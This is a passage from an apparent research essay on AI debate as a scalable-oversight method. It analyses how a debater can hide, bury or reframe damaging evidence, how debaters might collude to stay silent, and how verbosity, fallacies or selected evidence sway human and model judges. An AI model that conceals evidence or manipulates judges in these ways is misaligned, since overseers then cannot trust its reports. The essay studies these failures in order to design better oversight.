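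Public records can make silence easier to interpret. Buhai (2025), in *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks*, models a sealed file whose existence, current holder and review dates are public. If the holder could have released the file at a review but kept it, outsiders can rule out any contents that the holder would have released. If the dates and holder aren't public, outsiders can't tell which reviews the file has been through, so a delay is ambiguous. Similarly, a log showing that Alice opened the third result would bring k to 1 without revealing the result.

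### Whether the judge should commit to a rule

A judge might try to make Alice disclose a failed test by announcing in advance that it will treat silence as a failure. Suppose k is 0.5 and the judge promises to answer 0.33 whenever Alice doesn't show the test. She no longer gains by hiding a failure, so suppose she discloses it. But half the time she has no result to show, and the judge then answers 0.33 even though the evidence supports 0.90. If we measure error by the squared gap between the judge's probability and the truth (1 if the patch is safe, 0 if not), the promise raises the average error from about 0.08 to 0.23.

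A milder promise doesn't help either. Alice will disclose a failure only if the judge then gives her at least as high a probability as it would after silence. The accurate answers are 0.33 for a failure and 0.90 when she hasn't seen the test, so the judge would prefer to give her a lower probability after a failure. Given this constraint, it does best by giving the same answer in both cases. The most accurate such answer is 0.83, which is also its answer after silence if it promises nothing.

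In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) proved a general version of this result. They assume that the informed party tells the whole truth when it has nothing to gain by hiding any of it. Under their conditions, a judge who responds sensibly to the evidence does as well as one who commits in advance to the best possible rule.

One of those conditions, betweenness, requires that when the judge cannot tell two cases apart, the debater earns an amount between what it would earn if the judge knew it was in one case and what it would earn if the judge knew it was in the other. This holds when the reward is the judge's probability, because the judge's belief after silence is an average over the possible cases.

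*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives an example in which betweenness fails. A centrist politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the country, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The voter would elect the better challenger if sure enough which one it was, but otherwise prefers to re-elect the centrist. The politician therefore wins only if the voter stays unsure, and would like to say nothing in either case.

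Here the voter could gain by committing to treat silence as evidence for the left-wing challenger, which would remove the politician's reason to keep quiet. Without a binding promise, that reading of silence is hard to defend. Gieczewski and Titova point out that the politician could reply that silence benefits them whichever challenger is better, so it isn't evidence for either. A debater assigned the answer "the evidence is inconclusive" might be in the politician's position. Alice is not, because her reward rises with the judge's confidence that the patch is safe.

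### When disclosure has an uncertain cost

Even if everyone knows that Alice has the result, she may have to give up a turn to show it. Let the turn be worth c to her. If she shows a pass, the judge's credence becomes 0.99.

If the judge reads silence as a failure, Alice shows a pass as long as c is below about 0.65, which makes the judge's reading correct. But if the judge sees nothing suspicious in silence and stays at 0.90, showing a pass gains her only 0.09. She withholds it when c is above that, so this reading is also correct. When c is between 0.09 and 0.65, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the judge and Alice expect of each other.

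Bertomeu and colleagues study such costs when only the informed party knows how large they are. They treat Dye's case as a cost that is either zero or infinite, and also find that several equilibria can exist. To choose among them, they assume that the informed party can propose a reasonable interpretation of its own silence. This assumption selects the equilibrium in which silence is interpreted most favourably, which is the one at 0.90 in the patch example.

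In their analysis, unravelling can occur despite disclosure costs, contrary to a common claim. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, the penalty for silence can be so large that everyone discloses, even at a moderate cost. Uncertainty about the cost tends to reduce disclosure when costs are low or the underlying value is highly uncertain. One explanation is that some people then face a cost high enough to keep them quiet, which makes it harder to identify others who are hiding bad news.

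Uncertain disclosure costs can also lead people to reveal bad news. With a single fixed cost, only people with sufficiently good news disclose it. When costs vary, someone with a low cost may disclose a moderately bad result so that others don't suspect a worse one. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises in company managers' earnings forecasts, and their estimates suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely. A debater who admits one weakness may therefore still be hiding a worse one.

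### Are real judges sceptical enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. A sender saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. The theory predicts that senders will disclose every number except perhaps the lowest.

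Senders instead reported favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing numbers. Senders who expected receivers to be trusting tended to withhold more. Their expectations were accurate on average, so hiding bad numbers was a sensible response. Receivers' lack of scepticism was a problem mainly when they did not get repeated feedback, which judges of AI debates may also lack.

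Language models can also draw confident conclusions from selected evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed sets of social media posts about six news events to 14 models. The posts contained truthful material selected to suggest a rumour, but no single fragment established it. Across 1,090 rumours, proprietary models accepted the rumour 74.4% of the time on average, and open-weight models 70.3%. Twelve of the 14 models had acceptance rates above 65%.

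In one example, the posts mentioned hostages in a Sydney café and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded there were 13 hostages. Consulting more models helped little. Acceptance was still 59.6–75.0% across groups of models after a majority vote of five, and 57.7–69.5% when another model reviewed the posts and the five reports. The five models had all read the same posts, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased acceptance in the two small models for which Hu and colleagues report results.

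The models in the study read the posts as an ordinary public feed, so the results apply more to judges who take evidence at face value than to judges who know that an interested party chose it. The models' error also differs slightly from overlooking a failed test, because they filled gaps with connections that nobody had stated, whereas a judge who trusts Alice too much fails to ask what is missing. Hu and colleagues found that giving models the result of a separate check on whether any single post directly supported the claim made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

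### Judges that learn from selected evidence

An experiment from August 2026 examined what happens when a judge can learn how others select its evidence. It extended the image game of Irving and colleagues. The judge, a small neural network, sees 4 of an image's 36 cells and has to assign the image to one of ten classes. Agents that see the whole image choose which cells the judge sees. These agents don't learn, but search for the choices that work best against the current judge.

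In consultancy, one agent names a class and reveals the four cells that best support it. In debate, the first agent names a class, and then it and a critic each reveal two cells, either two at a time or one at a time. Because the first agent isn't rewarded for being right, it names whichever class it expects the judge to believe, so the honesty of its answer depends on the judge.

Choosing well what to reveal could in principle help the judge a great deal. On handwritten digits, the judge is right 60.6% of the time when it sees four random cells of an image, while a network that sees the whole image is right 99.2% of the time. If a helper always revealed the cells that best supported that network's answer, the judge would also reach 99.2%.

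The experimenters first used a frozen judge, which is a face-value judge trained on random cells and then left unchanged. The table gives the percentage of images for which the first agent named the right class. The altered versions remove simple statistical differences between classes. For the "no selection" column, the experimenters averaged the judge's opinion over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells and picked the top class.

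| Images | No selection | Consultancy | Debate, one cell at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, altered | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Objects and animals | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Objects and animals, altered | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Debate beat consultancy on all six sets of images, but it beat the average over random cells on only three, each time by less than two points. When the experimenters made the agents choose more randomly, consultancy improved, and with agents of equal strength the best debate result was still only 0.4 to 2.9 points above the random average. The critic mostly prevented the first agent from finding unusual sets of cells that fooled the judge, and added little information of its own.

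The experimenters then trained judges on the cells that agents selected against them, correcting each judge with the true class after every game. When the judge could also see the class that the agent named, accuracy under consultancy rose from 50.6% with the frozen judge to 75.5% with the trained one on the altered clothing images, and from 90.4% to 94.4% on ordinary digits. Part of the gain may come from a narrower search, since the agents searched every set of cells against the frozen judge but only about 1,300 sets against the trained one. Still, the results suggest that a judge can learn to discount selected evidence without an opponent's help.

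The experimenters also compared three ways of scoring the critic:

- **Asymmetric:** the critic names no class and simply tries to lower the judge's probability for the first agent's class. Criticism is cheap because the critic never has to defend an alternative.
- **Symmetric:** the critic names a class immediately after the first agent. The first agent's reward is the judge's probability for its class minus the probability for the critic's class, and the critic tries to make this as low as possible.
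- **Critic last:** the reward is the same as under the symmetric rule, but the critic names its class only after all four cells are visible.

These are the percentages for digits with trained judges, when each side in a debate reveals its two cells together:

| Protocol | Judge right, named classes hidden | First agent right, named classes hidden | Judge right, named classes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
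| Consultancy | 95.8 | (not reported) | 94.4 |
| Asymmetric debate | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Symmetric debate | 58.4 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Critic-last debate | 87.8 | 88.1 | 94.1 |

Under the symmetric rule, a judge who couldn't see the named classes did slightly worse than the original judge did with random cells. The critic often named the same class as the first agent, which fixed both rewards at zero whatever the judge believed. Neither agent then had a reason to reveal useful cells, and both left them out. Making the critic name its class last restores the incentive to reveal useful cells, because the critic can no longer fix the rewards before the evidence appears. This raised the judge's accuracy by 29 points, although the first agent named the right class less often than under the symmetric rule.

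When the judge could see the named classes, the three rules gave similar results and none clearly beat consultancy. The judge learned mostly to accept the first agent's answer. Accepting it worked because training penalised the judge for believing false claims that the cells could expose, so the agent gained little from making them. Revealing one cell at a time lowered accuracy on digits to 88–89%, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. In further tests on two image sets, letting the agents attach a one-bit message to each cell made almost no difference.

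In some cases, the judge was more accurate when it could tell which side had revealed each cell. Under the asymmetric rule, with the named classes hidden, it was right 92.3% of the time with that information and 87.0% of the time when the experimenters shuffled the cells. When cells were revealed one at a time, the figures were 85.2% and 73.7%. The advantage largely disappeared once the judge could see the named classes, perhaps because it had been using the order of the cells to work out what the first agent was claiming.

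These judges learned from experience how agents select evidence, unlike a language model that is only told in its prompt that a debater may be hiding something. They also never had to interpret silence, because the agents always revealed exactly four cells and knew the other 32. No agent could be unaware of the evidence, as Alice would be if she hadn't seen the test. The judges learned to be sceptical by being shown the true class of every training image, and supervisors won't have such answers for the questions on which they most need a debate.

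## Scoring debaters for thoroughness

A judge who takes Alice's silence as a sign that she is withholding unfavorable evidence has to know what evidence she holds. A designer could instead reward Alice for disclosing it, by scoring her partly on persuading the judge and partly on thoroughness. If thoroughness counts for enough of the score, she might report the failed test even though doing so lowers the judge's belief in her answer. However, it is difficult to distinguish a thorough debater from one who only looks thorough.

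### Three ways to award the score

The simplest design is an overall grade. After the debate, the judge rates how complete each debater's account was, perhaps from 1 to 5. The original proposal by Irving and colleagues comes close to this, since the judge decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. An overall grade needs no preparation and no help from Bob, but the judge has to know how much there was to tell. A judge who has never heard of the third test can only compare Alice's account with a typical complete account of a patch, so two well-explained passes may look complete.

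With a checklist, someone writes down before the debate the points that a thorough debater should cover, such as the result of every test run on a patch. The judge then only has to recognise each point in the transcript and check it against the evidence. The person who writes the list has to know what matters, which is easy for routine questions and hard for new ones. A general item such as "states the strongest evidence against its own answer" fits any debate, but the judge has to know what the strongest evidence is to apply it.

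Under a deduction rule, Alice starts with full marks and loses some if someone exposes an omission. Bob can mention the third test or a question can bring it out, so the judge doesn't need to know about it beforehand. But the judge must establish that the result is real, that it hurts Alice's case, that she hadn't already stated it and that she knew about it. Without a record showing that she opened the result, the judge must either penalize debaters who didn't know about a result or excuse every debater who claims not to have known.

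All three designs depend on someone noticing what is missing. A checklist that names the third test makes it easy to notice when that test is missing, but it makes an omission more likely to be exposed only if the omitted item is on the list.

### How much weight thoroughness needs

Let w be the share of Alice's score that depends on thoroughness. Her score is

(1 − w) × the judge's belief in her answer + w × thoroughness,

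where thoroughness is 1 unless someone exposes an omission, in which case it is 0. The judge takes evidence at face value, so the judge's belief ends at 0.33 whoever reports the failed test and at 0.90 if nobody does. As before, q is the probability that Bob or the judge exposes the omission. Alice then expects:

- if she discloses the failed test, (1 − w) × 0.33 + w;
- if she stays silent, (1 − w) × (0.90 − 0.57q) + w × (1 − q).

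Disclosure earns more when wq is greater than (1 − w) × 0.57 × (1 − q), or

w / (1 − w) > 0.57 × (1 − q) / q.

This is the earlier condition for a penalty, with w/(1 − w) as the size of the penalty relative to what persuasion pays.

| Exposure probability (q) | Weight needed (w) | Share of the score left for persuasion | Bob's gain in persuasion from exposing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
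| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0 | no weight is enough | – | – |

When Bob almost always finds what Alice leaves out, a small thoroughness score is enough to make her disclose it first, but the judge hardly needs her disclosure because Bob would usually reveal the evidence anyway. The score is weakest for evidence that only Alice holds. If Bob has no chance of finding the failure (q = 0), she gets full marks for thoroughness whether she discloses it or hides it.

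As with a fixed penalty, the most damaging evidence is the hardest to get a debater to disclose. Suppose w is 0.2 and q is 0.5. Alice gains by disclosing anything that would lower the judge's belief by less than 0.25. She would admit a mild problem that lowers the judge's belief from 0.90 to 0.75, but she would hide the failed test. The judge might then trust her more because she volunteered a weakness.

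Mistaken deductions raise the required weight. If the judge imagines an omission a fifth of the time when nobody has exposed a real one, disclosing the test protects Alice's thoroughness marks less well, and the required weight at q = 0.5 rises from 0.36 to 0.42. It would rise further if admitting one failure made the judge more likely to suspect others.

A large weight on thoroughness also leaves the debaters little reason to care about the answer. Suppose the judge grades thoroughness on a continuous scale and w is 0.84. Raising that grade by 0.10 then earns Alice as much as raising the judge's belief in her answer by more than 0.50. If she has one statement left, she'll do better by adding another caveat than by presenting a fact that settles the question. Bob also has less reason to expose the failed test, which earned him 0.57 when persuasion was the whole score and now earns him 0.09.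 If searching for omissions takes effort or uses up a turn, he may stop looking, which lowers q and raises the weight needed to get Alice to disclose.

### Earning the score without disclosing anything that matters

A longer statement can look more complete even when it is just as one-sided. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 human judges in which some debaters' speeches were lengthened by adding another supporting reason and the facts behind it. The longer speeches shifted verdicts towards that side by an estimated 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, so the experiment did not establish an effect of length alone. Some of the shift might also have been reasonable, since the extra reason was relevant. But the extra reason always favoured the speaker, and an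 overall grade for thoroughness could reward a debater for adding only reasons of that kind.

Models already write long, broad critiques without much encouragement. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, a 2026 paper, compared photo critiques by models and people. In its published examples, the models' critiques ran from 83 to 179 words and the people's from 21 to 84. The models covered most of a standard list of topics, whatever the photographer had asked. When one photographer explicitly set aside a focus problem and asked about composition, the smaller models still began with the focus problem. This kind of coverage would score well on a general checklist.

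Training on ratings of completeness could make this worse. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compared several ways of training models to criticise other models' answers. Critics trained on another model's preferences often wrote more thorough analyses, but they tended to make vague suggestions and sometimes criticised the wrong thing.

Alice can also make trivial admissions, such as that the patch notes contain a spelling mistake and that the installer is slow. These satisfy any rule that requires her to disclose weaknesses but doesn't specify which ones. A related trick is false balance, where Alice appears to have looked at both sides because she lists three reasons to install the patch and three reasons not to, but chooses objections so weak that the judge dismisses them.

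False balance can hurt an honest debater's case too. If the patch passed every test and has no serious faults, a judge who expects serious weaknesses will mark down an accurate account. At a weight of 0.84, Alice would gain by exaggerating a minor doubt even if doing so made the judge much less confident in a correct answer. The judge would then reach a worse verdict while giving her a higher grade for completeness.

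Burying the evidence is harder to prevent, because Alice does disclose it. Suppose she mentions the failed test in half a sentence, the judge notices it with probability b, and she gets full marks for thoroughness either way. Her expected score is

(1 − w) × (0.90 − 0.57b) + w.

Alice scores higher by mentioning the test in half a sentence than by disclosing the failure clearly. The difference is (1 − w) × 0.57 × (1 − b), where w is the weight on thoroughness and b is the probability that the judge notices the failure. With w = 0.36 and b = 0.5, she gains about 0.18. Raising w shrinks this advantage, but she never does worse than with a clear disclosure. Bob can draw attention to the half-sentence, but that only raises b, and Alice keeps her thoroughness marks because she did mention the test.

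Alice can also disclose the failure but present it as something other than a failure. In one example from *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, a photographer wasn't sure whether the blur across a picture was a mistake. The human critics diagnosed its cause, while small models praised it as selective focus that created depth. Alice could similarly call the third test "deliberately extreme". She would still get the point on a checklist that only covers whether she reported the result.

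Deducting points for specific omissions resists padding and trivial admissions better than giving an overall grade, because Bob can name the missing test however much else Alice has written. To discourage Alice from burying damaging evidence, the judge would also have to grade how clearly she stated it. One way is to ask the judge, before Bob replies, to name the strongest evidence against Alice's answer, and to give her credit only if the judge can. This tests whether the disclosure informed the judge, but it also makes Alice's score depend on how attentive the judge is.

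### Paying both debaters without encouraging a truce

If each debater earns a separate thoroughness score, the game is no longer zero-sum. The two persuasion scores still add up to 1 − w, but the two thoroughness scores can add up to anything from 0, if both debaters have an omission exposed, to 2w, if neither does.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hide one damaging fact of equal strength. If both facts come out, the judge's belief is unchanged, but each debater loses w in thoroughness marks. In a single debate, Bob still gains by exposing Alice's omission, because the judge moves towards his answer and his own thoroughness marks don't change. Over many debates, however, both would do better if neither mentioned the other's omissions, so a reward meant to encourage disclosure would give them a reason to keep quiet.

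Kovařík (2020), in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, warned that helpful-looking changes to the scoring could break debate by making it non-zero-sum. In his example, a debater spots a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused. Giving both sides low marks for thoroughness after a confusing debate could create the same incentive to withhold the flaw.

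Paying for relative thoroughness avoids this. Alice's score becomes

(1 − w) × the judge's belief in her answer + w × (her thoroughness − Bob's thoroughness),

and Bob's is the same with the roles reversed. The two scores always add up to 1 − w, so a truce cannot benefit both debaters. The weight that Alice's disclosure requires is unchanged, because hiding the test still puts w at risk. Bob now receives w when he exposes her omission, so at a weight of 0.84 he earns 0.93 for it, compared with 0.09 under separate payments. That gives him a strong reason to look for omissions, and q should rise as a result.

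Bob also gains 0.84 from a false allegation that the judge believes, but only 0.16 for moving the judge from certainty in Alice's answer to certainty in his own. A debate scored this way could turn into an argument about who left out what. The judge would need a quick way to check allegations and would probably have to penalize debaters for unfounded ones.

### Whether to punish a debater who misleads the judge

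Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether a judge should punish debaters caught in falsehoods or only take the new evidence into account. The same question arises if Bob shows that Alice concealed a failed test. Demski first considered a judge who favours whichever answer seems more likely to be true. If Bob catches Alice in a lie, that may be weak evidence that his answer is right, especially if both debaters are still bad at debating. The judge may therefore rule for Alice, and she learns nothing from being caught.

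Demski thought such a judge could also fail once the debaters became skilled. A judge who expects the first speaker to choose the true answer, leaving the second to defend a false one, has little reason to listen to the second speaker's criticism. The first speaker could then start making false claims with little risk.

The obvious alternative is a rule that the first debater to say something false loses. Demski illustrated the problem with a debate about the sum of a long list, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. To make an answer checkable, a debater has to split the list and state the sum of each half. But each extra claim gives the opponent something to attack, so a debater whom the judge already trusts does better by stating the total and refusing to explain it. The same rule would reward Alice for saying as little as possible about the patch, because it penalizes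 lies but not omissions.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, replied that judges should assume that each unchallenged statement could have survived a challenge in the time remaining. A debater who justifies its answer would then beat one who doesn't. He added that under rules then in development at OpenAI, a debater who had made an indefensible claim would eventually receive a penalty as well as lose the argument over that claim. He argued that if debate works and judges believe that it works, their verdicts will end up matching their honest opinions anyway.

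Christiano's answer handles unsupported claims better than omissions. Alice could defend the two passes she reported against any challenge, so assuming her statements are defensible does nothing to reveal the third test.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended having the judge report an honest opinion. She suggested starting the debaters' training with human debates, so that they don't depend entirely on verdicts for feedback. She also preferred yes-or-no questions with sides assigned in advance, because the judge then can't guess which debater is defending the falsehood. Demski agreed that this largely addressed his concern about judges who trust the first speaker, though he noted that many questions have answers such as "it depends".

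The judge can punish an omission without making the verdict less accurate, because a thoroughness deduction, like the separate penalty considered earlier, leaves the verdict at 0.33. This is the best argument for a thoroughness score, although the deduction works only on omissions that someone exposes.

Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* later proposed a scoring rule meant to encourage honest concessions. The judge scores each turn as it happens. A debater gains 1 point for a rebuttal that seems decisive, gets 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing, and loses 2 when their own argument is rebutted.

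The loss for being refuted has to be larger than the gain for a convincing rebuttal because a debater may get the last word. Suppose Alice can gain 1 point by making a false rebuttal that convinces the judge for the moment. With probability p, the debate ends before Bob can answer, and otherwise he refutes her. If a refuted debater lost only 1 point, she would expect 1 − (1 − p) = p, which is better than the 0 she gets for conceding for any p above 0. With a loss of 2, she expects 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, so conceding is better whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

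This rule isn't zero-sum, and Demski acknowledged that it could go wrong. If debaters can always find a false rebuttal that convinces the judge, each can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, so they may both prefer to give up early. Short debates wouldn't be a sign of this problem, because honest debaters would also concede quickly. After discussing the rule with the researcher Rohin Shah, Demski conceded that he had not given much of an argument for preferring a non-zero-sum rule. If dishonest debaters can always produce another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under either kind of scoring.

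The rule also gives Alice no points for volunteering the failed test. If Bob raises the test, she can concede it with little penalty, but if he never does, her case is unharmed and she loses no points.

### What existing debate rubrics score

The published rubrics for AI debates below reward good argument but don't mention omitted evidence. *InspireDebate* (2025) has a model judge score emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance. *R-Debater* (2025) uses acceptability, inference and defeasibility, relevance, and robustness and rhetorical clarity. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's instructions base the verdict solely on whether Alice's original answer is correct.

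Other rubrics come closer. The judging criteria in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) include deductions for unsupported claims and misrepresented evidence. A strict judge might count a misleading selection as misrepresentation, but the same instructions tell debaters to prioritise sources that strongly support their side. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had judges track dropped arguments, which are points a debater leaves unanswered. Under that rule, Alice would lose marks for ignoring the failed test if Bob raised it, but not for keeping quiet about it if he didn't know.

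Liu and colleagues adapted a rubric from school debating competitions. A model judge gave each side up to 5 points for clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. The conduct criterion, which includes not being evasive, comes closest to disclosure. A judge could mark Alice down for dodging a question about the third test, but only if someone asked her about it.

### How reliably judges apply a rubric

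A rubric that scored omissions would still be only as reliable as the judge applying it. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on a task close to the overall-grade design. The models rated 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5 on how well each supported its side, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of 15 people per speech.

Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. Stronger models often ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores. One of them matched the human raters' average of about 4 for speeches by human experts, but gave speeches written by the early language model GPT-2 an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than the raters did.

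This pattern favours relative scoring, because a judge who is equally harsh on both debaters doesn't change the difference between their marks. But the models' harshness varied with who had written the speech, so subtracting one mark from the other would not always remove it. Agreement with human raters is also a limited test of scoring for thoroughness, because the raters were not checking for facts that the speaker had left out.

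The October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues gives a more direct reason to distrust high marks. The debates concerned short detective stories, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story, while the human judges read only the debate. In some versions, the experimenters rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement:

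- anchoring, which keeps returning to a fact from the opening as the point of comparison for everything else;
- fallacies, such as presenting two options as the only ones;
- jargon that sounds expert but adds no evidence;
- verbosity, which adds a further supporting reason.

Across all four techniques, these changes shifted human verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

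Before any person saw a debate, both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30 on the rubric. The experimenters used the model judge's feedback to regenerate debates that fell short until they passed. The final debates show that a speech can contain a deliberate fallacy and still earn a mark that the rubric classes as excellent. The debaters also passed despite opening, as instructed, with facts selected to favour their own side. Because the experimenters regenerated failing debates, the final set can't show how often a model judge would catch a fallacy.

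The same study tested the debates on six model judges, but those results can't show how easily models are swayed. The experimenters kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, which guaranteed that the final set would show a shift in that direction.

Noticing the manipulation partly protected judges from it. Only 30% correctly identified the rewritten side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). If thoroughness grades have a similar bias, a debater could lose more marks for speaking second than for leaving something out.

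Judges who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that checklists might direct judges' attention to such evidence, though they did not test this. The judges who focused on physical evidence may simply have been more careful readers.

Model judges may not be a safe replacement for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after a debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The models started with much higher accuracy, so they had less room to improve. Still, a judge that can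 become less accurate after a debate is a doubtful choice for deciding what the debaters should have mentioned.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A thoroughness score assumes that Alice can put into words what is wrong with her case. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using models that are now several generations old. They trained the same model to answer questions, say whether an answer contained a flaw, and describe the flaw.

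To compare the model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to explain them, the researchers had it write two answers to the same question. In one condition, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model critiqued each answer, people judged how serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious critique. If choosing by ratings yields better answers than choosing by critiques, the model can detect problems that it doesn't manage to explain.

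The ratings did better than the critiques on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, but worse on six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension test. As models became more capable, the gap for summaries stayed about the same, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap would close in general.

They did not attribute the whole gap to specific knowledge that the model failed to state. The model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is bad without finding any particular error. The models also had no reason to hide flaws, since they were trained to imitate human critiques. The results therefore concern the ability to explain a problem, and a debater with a motive to conceal one could disclose even less.

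Later work treats detecting a flaw and explaining it as separate skills. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics first to detect errors and then to give useful feedback. In its worked examples, the critic could detect an error after the first stage, and after the second it could also suggest how to correct it. Training can apparently improve how well a model explains the flaws it finds, though a few chosen examples can't show how much of the gap between detecting and explaining flaws remains.

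Some models also fail to find the flaws in their own work. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) asked models to find errors in reasoning about audio recordings, including their own reasoning. Several models, including some of the strongest critics overall, did worse on their own reasoning than on other models'. If Alice has the same weakness, she may honestly fail to see that a piece of evidence damages her case, even if Bob would notice at once.

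Debaters can also misjudge how well their case is going. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between models current in early 2025 and asked each debater privately how likely it was to win. Average confidence started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the final round, although only one side could win. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up at least 75% confident. The weight calculation assumes that Alice knows how much a disclosure would hurt her case and how likely she is to be exposed, but debaters this overconfident may not know either.

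Alice loses the same number of points whether she hid the failed test, failed to see that it mattered or couldn't explain why it did. A larger deduction can change what she chooses to say only in the first case. The gap that Saunders and colleagues measured suggests a way to tell some of these cases apart. If Alice privately rates her answer as probably flawed but mentions no flaw in the debate, the judge has reason to question her further, even without knowing the flaw. This works only while her private rating is honest, so the rating should not affect her debate score. Proposals to reward confessions separately rest on the same principle.

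## Debate rules that draw out damaging evidence

A thoroughness deduction lowers Alice's score only if somebody discovers that she left out the failed test. Designers can make discovery more likely, or concealment less attractive, by changing the rules about which answers the debaters defend, what they have to state, who may question them and which records each side can read.

### Letting debaters choose their answers

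Alice has a reason to hide the failed test only because she is defending the patch. If she could choose her answer after seeing the evidence, she could argue that the patch is unsafe and use the failed test as her best evidence.

Feature debate, the model by Kovařík and Carey, lets debaters choose their answers first and rewards whoever is closer to the judge's final belief. Suppose only Alice knows about the third test. Bob expects the judge to end at 0.90, so he answers 0.90. If Alice also answers 0.90 and keeps quiet, both score zero. If she answers 0.33 and reveals the failure, the judge ends at 0.33 and she scores 0.57. Alice could safely hide this damaging evidence when sides were assigned, but choosing her own answer lets her gain by revealing it, and she gains most when nobody else has it.

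Few other rules reward a debater for private evidence, but this one has two weaknesses. First, if Bob also knows about the test, both debaters answer 0.33, which is right, but their rewards are zero whatever the judge believes, so neither has a reason to show the judge why. The image experiment had the same problem until its designers made the critic name its class last. Second, letting Alice choose her answer helps only if she has no other stake in it. If she wrote the patch and wants the company to install it, she may still defend it.

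Debate rules could also let debaters switch sides partway through. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has each model consider its opponent's evidence at every turn, then either keep its answer or adopt the opposing one. A model that has switched no longer has to defend its first answer, so it can admit what was wrong with it. But models switch in response to their opponent's evidence, so the rule does little to make a model disclose evidence its opponent has never seen, such as a failed test.

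### Requiring a stated probability

If Alice reports only the two passes, everything she says is true. Suppose the rules also require her to state how likely the patch is to be safe, given everything she knows. The honest answer is 0.33, so if she says 0.90, she has misstated her own belief. The judge could ask for this probability without knowing about the third test. But it has to be the probability of the disputed answer, that the patch is safe. Asking for her confidence in each claim separately would reveal little, because she can be honestly certain that the patch passed the first two tests.

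Holland and colleagues analyse a protocol of this kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024. A prover claims that a program with random steps outputs 1 at least two-thirds of the time. At each step, the prover states the probability of the next bit in the program's record. A cross-examiner either accepts the number, and the next bit is drawn at random, or stops the game and disputes it. The verifier then checks only the disputed number, with help from an outside source of answers, and whoever is right wins. If the cross-examiner never objects, the prover wins.

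That protocol works because the verifier can settle a dispute about any one number, but nobody can look up what Alice believes about the patch. A designer could wait to see whether the patch causes a fault and deduct points for the squared gap between her number and the outcome. Saying 0.90 when the evidence supports 0.33 raises her expected squared error by 0.32. But because the gap is squared, small exaggerations add little to the expected deduction. If the judge adopts her number and the designer deducts five times the squared error, she does best by overstating the probability by 0.10. The deduction also works only if somebody eventually observes the outcome, and a debater who sincerely overrates its own case, as many did in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, will give a misleading number without concealing anything.

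### Questions from the judge

If the judge asks "Did the patch fail any test?", Alice can confess, lie or dodge the question. Lying is risky when the log is verifiable, and an attentive judge can notice a dodge. The judge can ask this without knowing about the third test, but has to think of asking about failures. A catch-all question, such as whether Alice knows anything that would lower the judge's belief, covers more evidence, but it lets her decide that a failure on an "extreme" test doesn't count.

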